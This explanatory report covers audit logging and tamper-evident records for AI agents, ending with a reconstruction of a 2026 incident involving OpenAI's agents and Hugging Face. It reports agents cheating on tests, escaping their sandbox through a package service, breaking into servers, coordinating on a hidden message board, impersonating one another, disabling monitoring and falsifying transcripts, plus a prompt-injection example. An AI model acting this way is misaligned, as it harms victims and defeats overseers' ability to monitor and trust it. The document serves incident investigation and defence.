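OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set common names for the details of model and tool calls, such as gen_ai.request.model for the model's name, so that one search can cover several products. Claude Code uses these names for some details of model requests but its own names for tool events. Codex also has its own event names, such as codex.tool_decision, according to *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026). A company that runs both products has to translate between the two sets of names before it can search their records together.

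### Who performed the action

If the agent uses the support worker's login, the database records that the worker read the record, and its log may not show that the agent was involved. Claude Code has no service account of its own, so its events also name the developer who started the session. When a developer connects with an API key instead of a Claude account, the events contain only an installation ID and a session ID, unless the company adds the developer's name.

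Giving the agent a separate identity solves this problem but creates another, since the database then knows which agent read the record but not who asked it to. The records therefore need both identities. To link the read to everything behind it, they also need:

- any other agent that passed the task on
- the versions of the agent, the model and the tool
- an identifier for the credential, but not the secret itself
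- the person or rule that approved the action
- the instruction that led to it, and where that instruction came from.

Some platforms already record much of this. According to Microsoft, the audit record for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, has fields for the agent's ID and version, the plugins and their versions, and the model. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, records whether an approval came from a setting, a hook, a one-time click or a permanent "always allow".

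The instruction is the hardest item to record properly. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork says that every event includes the ID of the user prompt that started the work. But if a customer's email contains a planted instruction to fetch 500 other records and the agent follows it, those 500 reads have the same prompt ID, and anyone who relied on the ID alone would blame the user. Microsoft's record can flag a file or message in which its software detected a prompt injection, but it doesn't flag attacks the software misses.

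### What three platforms record

The main records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft offer companies differ most in whether they include conversation text. The table draws on Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, OpenAI's *Governance* and Microsoft's audit documentation.

| | Claude Code and Cowork | Codex | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | Compliance API | Compliance Platform | Purview audit log |
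| Which customers get it | Enterprise | Enterprise and Edu | Organisations with auditing switched on |
| Text of prompts and responses | Included | Included | Left out (message IDs only) |
| Record of tool use | Content of tool calls | Tool calls | Files and other resources accessed, and plugins |
| Main exclusion | Conversations on Anthropic's developer platform | Use with an API key | The wording of the conversation |
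| How long records last | 30 days for local transcripts, 180 days for audit log exports | Up to 30 days | 180 days by default |
| What the customer must do | Have the organisation's Primary Owner switch it on | Download the logs before they expire | Nothing further |

Anthropic's audit log exports are a separate record with much less detail. They list events such as sign-ins, file uploads and new conversations. Anthropic says they identify each chat by an ID and omit its title and content. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, says the Codex activity that OpenAI's platform exports includes tool calls, plugins and access tokens.

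Claude Code and Codex can also send OpenTelemetry data to a system the company runs, which avoids the vendor's time limits. Both leave this export off by default and hide the text of prompts even when it is on, as *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) confirms for Codex. Claude Code also hides the arguments of tool calls and replaces the names of tools on user-added MCP servers with "mcp_tool". If the company turned on the export but kept the other defaults, it would learn that the support worker's agent had called some outside tool, but not that the tool was get_customer or that the customer was number 4411.

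An investigator has to look in two places to reconstruct a Copilot conversation. CIAOPS's guide for administrators, *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), explains that the log records that a conversation happened and which files it accessed. The text of the conversation is in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*, and a company's retention policy may delete it before the log entry expires.

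The entries can also expire at different times. *Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot logging, notes that Microsoft's premium audit service keeps records from SharePoint, its file-sharing system, for a year but Copilot records for 180 days, unless the customer sets a longer period. Eight months after an incident, a company may still see that somebody's account opened a file but have lost the entry linking that access to a Copilot conversation.

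Incidents can go unnoticed for more than 30 days. Anthropic took longer than that to discover the false police tip, and OpenAI took longer than that to document the Medicare breach. A customer in a similar position who relied on a 30-day record would have found no logs of the incident left. OpenAI advises customers who want a longer record to download the logs continuously.

### Gaps in the logs

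Cowork had the most serious documented gap. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and told customers not to enable it for regulated work. Anthropic later announced beta Compliance API coverage that closed much of this gap, in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, and its current documentation no longer labels the coverage as beta. Only Enterprise customers get this coverage. Smaller companies on the Team plan can export Cowork's OpenTelemetry data, which Anthropic had said in March was no replacement for audit logging.

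At launch, the wider coverage also excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions that customers ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced audit logs for Anthropic's developer platform on 30 March, but these logs do not contain prompts or responses.

OpenAI had closed a similar gap in December 2025 by adding Codex usage logs to its compliance platform. But Vaughan reported in April 2026 that Codex exported no telemetry when another program ran it as an MCP server. A company that uses Codex this way should check that events arrive before relying on them.

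Some gaps in the logs come from settings that users control. Until version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a developer using a detailed tracing feature could redirect its logs away from the company's chosen collection point. Anthropic has fixed this, but a developer can still turn off a type of record unless the administrator locks that setting too. Cowork can also lose records by accident, because events disappear without an error message if the company's network rules don't allow the log collector's address. Submitting a test prompt and looking for it in the log takes a few minutes and would reveal most of these problems.

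### The fields that 23 experts propose

None of these platforms has logs designed around a common list of what an investigator needs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) provides such a list for security incidents, with 17 elements in three groups. It was developed with input from 23 experts in universities and industry.

| Group | Proposed fields | In the customer record example |
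|---|---|---|
| The agent and its run | Messages, reasoning text, data read and written, source and version of outside data, autonomy allowed, autonomy used | The customer's email, notes the agent had saved earlier, and whether the worker had to approve the read |
| What the agent can do | Trust boundaries, tools available, tools used, actions on the operating system, agent identity, chain of delegation, authentication tokens | The version of get_customer, its arguments and response, and the login it used |
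| How its parts work together | Planned agents, agents actually used, messages between them, coordination protocols | Whether another agent had passed on the request |

Several fields record both what the design allowed and what happened. For example, the autonomy field might show that the platform lets users require approval for every database read, but that this worker had clicked "always allow" weeks before. Investigators who knew only the intended setting would wrongly assume that somebody had checked the read.

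Memory needs particular care because an agent can change it. The experts want platforms to record every read and write, along with a version number for each outside source, or a full copy if the agent can write to it. If an attacker plants a note in the agent's memory in May and the agent acts on it in August, a copy of the memory from August shows the note but not which session saved it.

An earlier framework, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), also covers incidents without an attacker. It looks for causes in the agent's development, its surroundings and its handling of the task. One example is a support agent that offers generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up a customer's orders. The conversation would show only a poor answer, and the investigator would need the tool's error message to explain it. Pustozerova and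 colleagues add the fields that matter most for attacks, including changes to memory, trust boundaries and messages between agents.

Current logs could supply many of these fields, but not all. For example, Claude Code removes the model's extended reasoning even when a company configures it to export complete requests and responses. The list is also based on expert opinion, and the paper does not specify which fields should be mandatory. Some fields may be of little use.

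International guidance drawn up in Singapore in 2026 overlaps with the experts' list. It calls for logs of inputs, tool calls with their parameters and outcomes, and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. That last item is ambitious because a model's written reasoning may not mention what influenced its decisions. The guidance on auditability does not cover memory accesses, tool versions or levels of autonomy, so the experts' list is more useful for designing a log.

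The Singapore guidance is clearer about who should handle logging. Agent developers should build it, and the companies that deploy agents should protect the logs and set up alerts. Whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent. The guidance also recommends that developers let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. The support worker could then notice 500 unexpected reads the same afternoon, long before an investigator opened the log.

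### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall into this category, while one that answers billing questions probably would not. Three provisions apply:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
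- **Article 26(6)** sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system.

Lawmakers have deferred these requirements. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which deals with products under EU safety law, such as toys.

The articles do not name fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Two providers could therefore both claim to comply even if only one can show which tool read a record and on whose behalf. Technical standards may eventually settle which fields are required.

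The minimum period of six calendar months lasts 181 to 184 days, so Microsoft's 180-day default for Copilot is slightly too short and OpenAI's 30-day default is far too short. Companies with high-risk systems will have to extend these periods or keep their own copies. Even six months may be too short when an attacker plants instructions gradually, because the first entries can expire before anyone suspects a problem.

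The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but only those that cause harms the Act lists. If an attacker took over an agent without causing any of these harms, the provider would not have to report it.

### What fuller logs cost

The size of a log depends heavily on how the platform saves the text. Each request to a model contains the whole conversation so far, so a log of complete requests stores the early messages again and again. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in one run and each adds 5 KB to the conversation. The log takes up 500 KB if the platform saves the conversation once, but 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 25,250 KB, or about 25 MB, if it saves every request in full.

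For a company with 1,000 such runs a day, 180 days of complete requests would take up about 4.5 TB, compared with 90 GB if it saved each message once. Claude Code limits the volume by truncating each request at 60 KB by default, but in this example that would truncate every request from the thirteenth onwards. Saving only what changed at each step is a better way to reduce the volume, as long as the log also includes any summary that replaced earlier text.

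Privacy is a harder problem. A full transcript of the support worker's session contains a copy of customer 4411's record, which security staff can read even if they have no access to the customer database. If the customer asks the company to erase the data, it must also search the logs. The worker's prompts may reveal private matters too. Pustozerova and colleagues note that extensive logging conflicts with the data protection principle of collecting no more data than necessary.

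Logs can also expose secrets. When tool details are switched on, Claude Code exports full shell commands, including any passwords in them. Anthropic recommends filtering out such values before storage. The attacker who broke into Cursor found credentials in stored agent sessions. The experts' list includes authentication tokens, but a log that contained working tokens would be an obvious target. The log can instead record a token's ID or fingerprint, which identifies the credential without letting readers use it.

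An incident report can leak information even if the log is well protected. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company mainly to make it disclose confidential details in the subsequent report. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should contain from what developers should keep and give to investigators on request.

A company can apply the same idea inside its own systems by keeping a long-term record of who used which tool on which customer number, with no text from the conversation, and storing full transcripts separately where few people can open them. It could notice 500 unexpected reads from the first record and find the email that caused them in the transcripts. Deleting the transcripts after 30 days would limit the privacy risk, but the company should keep them for several months if an agent can send messages or submit forms to outsiders, because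 the people affected may take that long to complain.

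## How logs are protected from alteration

Anyone who can alter a record of the customer lookup can hide what the agent did. An investigator therefore needs to know who wrote each record and who could have changed it since.

### Who writes the log

| Who writes it | What it can see | What it can miss | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own instructions, actions and results | Whatever it leaves out or misdescribes | The agent, or anyone whose text misleads it |
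| The harness | Messages to and from the model, tool calls, results and approvals | What happens inside a tool | Whoever controls the computer, sometimes including the agent |
| A gateway between agent and tools | Calls and results that pass through it | The conversation, and tools that bypass it | The gateway's operator, often the same company |
| The outside service | Requests it receives and changes to its own data | Why the agent made a request, and what it did elsewhere | The service's operator |

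Letting the agent write its own log is easy but gives the weakest evidence. An attacker who plants an instruction that makes the agent read 500 customer records can also make it log only one.

The harness handles every message, so it is a better recorder, but it may store the log where the agent can alter it. For example, an agent with the user's full privileges could edit Claude Code's plaintext transcript. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is a good reason to deny agents any authority over their own recorder.

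A gateway can run under an account that the agent cannot use. The outside service's log is usually the hardest for the agent's operator to alter, but it shows only that service's part of the work.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. In a hash chain, each log entry stores a code computed from its own text and the previous entry's code:

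h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here H is the hash function, r(i) is the text of entry i, and h(i) is the code stored with it. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h(0).

Suppose the log has three entries, and someone changes the second from "reads 500 customer records" to "reads 1 customer record". The codes below are invented. Real ones from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

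| Entry | Original text | Stored code | Code recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker asks about customer 4411 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent reads 500 customer records | b94a | 5d20 |
| 3 | Agent replies to the worker | 03f8 | e6a7 |

A verifier who recomputes the second code gets 5d20, but the log contains b94a. If the attacker replaces b94a with 5d20, the third code no longer matches, because it depends on the second. The attacker has to replace every later code too.

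An attacker who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain almost instantly, since anyone can compute the hash function. The rebuilt chain is consistent throughout. Its second and third codes differ from the original ones, but a verifier who never saw the originals can't detect the change.

### Signatures and outside checkpoints

One defence is to make the codes depend on a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against 500 tampering attempts, including edits, deletions and forged codes, and the chain detected all of them. The simulated attacker did not have the key, and each deletion removed an entry from the middle of the log, where a chain detects deletions most reliably.

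Signatures work similarly, except that anyone with the public key can check them. Neither method helps if the attacker finds the secret key on the computer that holds the log. The key should therefore be on a separate machine, or the logging program should keep changing it.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and stops an attacker from reading entries written before a break-in or altering them undetected. After each entry, the program can derive a new key from the old one and then erase the old one. An attacker who steals the current key cannot use it to recover earlier keys, but can still write false entries from then on.

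The other defence is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest code and entry number that the operator stores where the attacker cannot change it. A checkpoint recording "entry 3, code 03f8" exposes both the rebuilt chain and a log that someone has cut short. Without the checkpoint, the first two entries would pass as a complete log, because nothing in them shows that a third existed.

Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten, so a company that saves a checkpoint every hour could lose up to an hour of reliable history. A checkpoint also cannot restore deleted entries. Restoring them requires a copy of the log on another system.

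Who holds the checkpoint matters when the company itself is under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may show tampering but still requires trust in the operator. A customer in a dispute would want the checkpoint stored with an independent timestamping service or in a public log.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

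A verifier may have to recompute thousands of hashes to check one entry in a simple hash chain. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the program hashes each record, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then combines those two hashes into a single hash, the root. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any record changes the hashes above it, including the root.

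To prove that record 3 is in the tree without showing the verifier the other three records, the operator supplies the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, combines that with the hash of records 1 and 2, and compares the outcome with a trusted copy of the root.

Each level halves the number of hashes, so a proof needs one hash per level. Twenty levels are enough for 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

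In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach developed a tree-based log for systems whose users do not trust the operator. The operator has to prove that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The method depends on auditors to request these proofs. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

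The web already uses public Merkle-tree logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to record the certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in the Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. It intercepts each tool call and logs the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the code versions, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

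The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches, usually of 100. It builds a Merkle tree for each batch and combines the root with the previous batch's code. It records the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The operator keeps the entries and can encrypt them, giving an auditor the keys to selected ones.

The researchers tested logs of up to 10,000 simulated events, along with 38 events from real coding runs and 100 transactions on a test blockchain. They measured detection by making each kind of change at ten positions in a simulated log.

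| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two conflicting versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because no later entry could reveal them. The Merkle tree detected these changes because the recorder had already saved the batch's hashes. Detecting two conflicting versions of the log required an outside reference, since each version was internally consistent. The test produced no false alarms, but it covered only changes the researchers had planned for.

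Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because closing a batch involves preparing and signing a blockchain transaction. These delays are negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the researchers project a blockchain cost of $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, events from about the last 100 seconds would lack outside protection. Batches of 10 would shorten this to about 10 seconds but raise the cost on the low-cost network to $22.95.

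The researchers did not test the prototype against simpler alternatives, such as signed summaries or a timestamping service. They acknowledge that a hash chain with storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already agree on an auditor. A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they both trust.

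### False and missing entries

All these methods protect an entry after the recorder writes it. They cannot show that the entry is true or that the recorder captured every event. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry to protect.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

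Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three together, SWE-agent rejected them and saved neither the calls nor the rejection. Unrecorded rejections like this occurred in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, although the logs looked complete.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. In a test using 115 logs and a copy of each with one item altered, one model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37% of the altered copies.

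A second record worked much better. The researchers ran a separate program outside the harness that logged all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. They then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two records. This comparison exposed all 28 falsified logs. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

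The second record also has to cover more than the model's messages. In one experiment, the harness changed the result of a software test from fail to pass before the model or the log received it. The traffic record contained the same false result, but the process record showed that the test had failed, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

The tasks lasted up to seven minutes and involved only five harnesses, so longer or more varied work could be harder to check. The operator could also falsify both records. For one set of runs, the researchers guarded against this by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched their own records exactly.

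No widely used framework seems to offer this protection yet. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They based this on a language model's analysis of the source code, and a model from another vendor also found none.

Comparing independent records can also test whether somebody approved an action. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives a constructed example of a company that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. An intact hash chain around the agent's log would not reveal the missing approval.

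### Draft standards for agent logs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has not settled on a format for agent logs. The most detailed proposal is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026). Its latest revision, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It is an individual submission without the backing of an IETF working group, so companies should not treat it as a standard.

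The draft requires a hash chain, but signatures and outside timestamps are optional. Agents with little or no verified identity may write their own logs. For other agents, the draft recommends a separate recorder with its own signing key. High-risk systems must also record the authorisation before any action that changes outside data, and the result after it. This adds one entry per action, but investigators would be able to spot a gap when an authorisation has no matching result.

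*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a related proposal, has progressed further. An IETF working group adopted it, and it is still a draft, now called AIMS. According to Zhao, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields leave out details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing where the agent sent a file.

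EU law does not fill the gap, because Article 12 of the AI Act does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

### Storage, keys and deletion

The second record that Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked. In the form they stored it, it took up 2.78 times the space, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step.

Keys need continuing attention. If a company loses its encryption keys, the chain may still verify, but nobody can read the entries. If a thief copies the signing key, signatures made after that prove little. Someone also has to keep old public keys available for as long as investigators might need to check old logs.

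Protecting logs from alteration is hardest to reconcile with the duty to delete personal data. If a customer asks the company to erase their data, removing a log entry that contains it breaks the hash chain and looks like tampering. Sharif's draft proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash and gives the date and reason for deletion, so the rest of the chain can still be checked. A dishonest operator could use a tombstone to hide an embarrassing entry, so somebody outside the team that runs the agent should approve each deletion.

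The remaining hash may also reveal the deleted data. If the company hashed only a four-digit customer number, anyone with the hash could hash all 10,000 possible numbers and find the match. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this, provided the company erases that value along with the data.

Operators can also encrypt the content and destroy the key when someone requests deletion. In the Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one entry's key is not enough, because the operator can derive it again from the batch's key. Destroying the batch's key could make up to 99 other entries unreadable unless the operator has protected them separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys always satisfies data protection law, since the remaining details may still identify someone.

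A company can avoid much of this problem if it already stores conversation text apart from its long-term record. It chains only the long-term record and replaces the customer numbers in it with random reference numbers. It can then delete a customer's data from the separate store without touching the chain. Investigators lose the deleted text but can still establish that the agent made 500 reads and when.

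## Reconstructing an incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test of the agents' hacking ability and had switched off the safeguards that its public products use. Several groups of investigators have since published findings based on different records.

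The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's disclosures and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### The test and the intrusion

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a specific flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that normally restrain them. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

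Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's tests had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July they exploited a flaw in this service to access the internet. They then found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 production servers, collect internal credentials and download four private code repositories.

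METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through the package service, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

### Four design choices

| Design choice | What it made easier | How it widened the harm | How it hindered attribution |
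|---|---|---|---|
| A package service that many workloads shared | Agents could install software without open internet access. | One flaw gave agents a way out. | Outside requests came from the service and did not identify an agent. |
| One credential for many workloads | OpenAI had fewer credentials to manage. | In June, agents used it to gain administrator access. | The credential did not show which agent had used it. |
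| Weak separation between agents | One service could supply them all. | One agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others. | Agents chose their own names and could post under another's. |
| Exposed credentials at other services | Users did not have to log in repeatedly. | Agents could act as real Hugging Face users. | The activity appeared under those users' accounts. |

The weak separation was the main reason individual cheating became a large attack. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them where the others could read them. When an agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers the next day, hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in.

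The shared credential mattered more in June than in July. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July because the permissions they needed to install packages also let them leave messages. Replacing a broad credential with narrower access does not isolate agents from each other if they can still write to the same place.

Attribution was hardest for Hugging Face. The agents worked mainly from a sandbox that an unrelated customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, so an investigator who followed the traffic back would reach that customer first. Inside OpenAI, it was hard to tell the agents apart. One agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, and some agents began signing their messages cryptographically afterwards.

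### Warnings before and after the break-in

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the package service since 12 May, and on 26 May some used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access around that time.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning inside the research network. | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
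| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have administrator access to the package service. | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents. | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detects unusual activity linked to the package service. | Responders begin stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. |
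| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | The two companies connect their investigations. |

The alert on 27 June came a day after agents gained administrator access. Responders already knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The agents still kept their access for another eight days, until their own traffic overloaded the service and caused the outage.

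OpenAI then repaired the flaw it had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance, even though the responders on 27 June had seen it. The company already had the information but failed to pass it on, so more logging would not have solved this problem. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website six minutes after midnight UTC.

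Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The response on 19 July was also delayed. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's research infrastructure, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

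OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this assessment. Detection also does little good if the run continues, as it did after the June alert.

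### How the two companies made the connection

On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had driven the attack. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

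The agents had stored those credentials, among other files, in somebody else's account at another company. Thieves often pass stolen credentials on, so the match showed only that the two incidents might be the same. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account in its investigation, which made the connection much stronger. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

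Nine days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI had still not identified the attack from its own records. To do so, it needed a victim that had detected the intrusion, kept track of the stolen credentials and could compare findings with OpenAI.

### Reconstructing the attack from logs

While removing the agents from its systems, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the Modal customer's sandbox. It matched these with logs from its own platform. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

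Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

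These logs recorded the agents' actions but not their reasons. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which had the agents' messages and written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI ran no such check.

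OpenAI's report still describes the cheating as an attempt to find solutions online. METR's explanation rests on more direct evidence than one inferred from commands, even though the agents' written reasoning has gaps.

METR and Redwood studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To test whether the collection was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the message board. Some sections of the transcripts had disappeared when the agents' containers reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

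Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small in scale, but it could not rule out larger changes that it had failed to detect. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two organizations may be referring to different logs, but neither report explains the difference.

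Some evidence also survived on the public internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by outside researchers in September, describes more than 80,000 pieces of attack code they recovered from public web links. Hugging Face confirmed the code matched its own findings, but it had not known about the links, which had stayed online for over two months. The links also contained Hugging Face credentials, which the company had revoked in July.

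### The limits of the independent review

The METR and Redwood researchers had much better access than most outsiders get, but OpenAI set important limits:

- **Time:** Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- **Scope:** They could examine seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI's response, its planned remedies and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope.
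- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the review. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone.
- **Access:** The researchers could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask OpenAI for data.

METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

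The incomplete data caused mistakes. On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought a name in many of the messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit, a fuller set of transcripts showed that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the other agents' work.

The researchers also had too much text to read themselves. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens (the word fragments that models process), one person reading full time would need about 160 years to finish them. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

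These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages, which the researchers could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had deliberately lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

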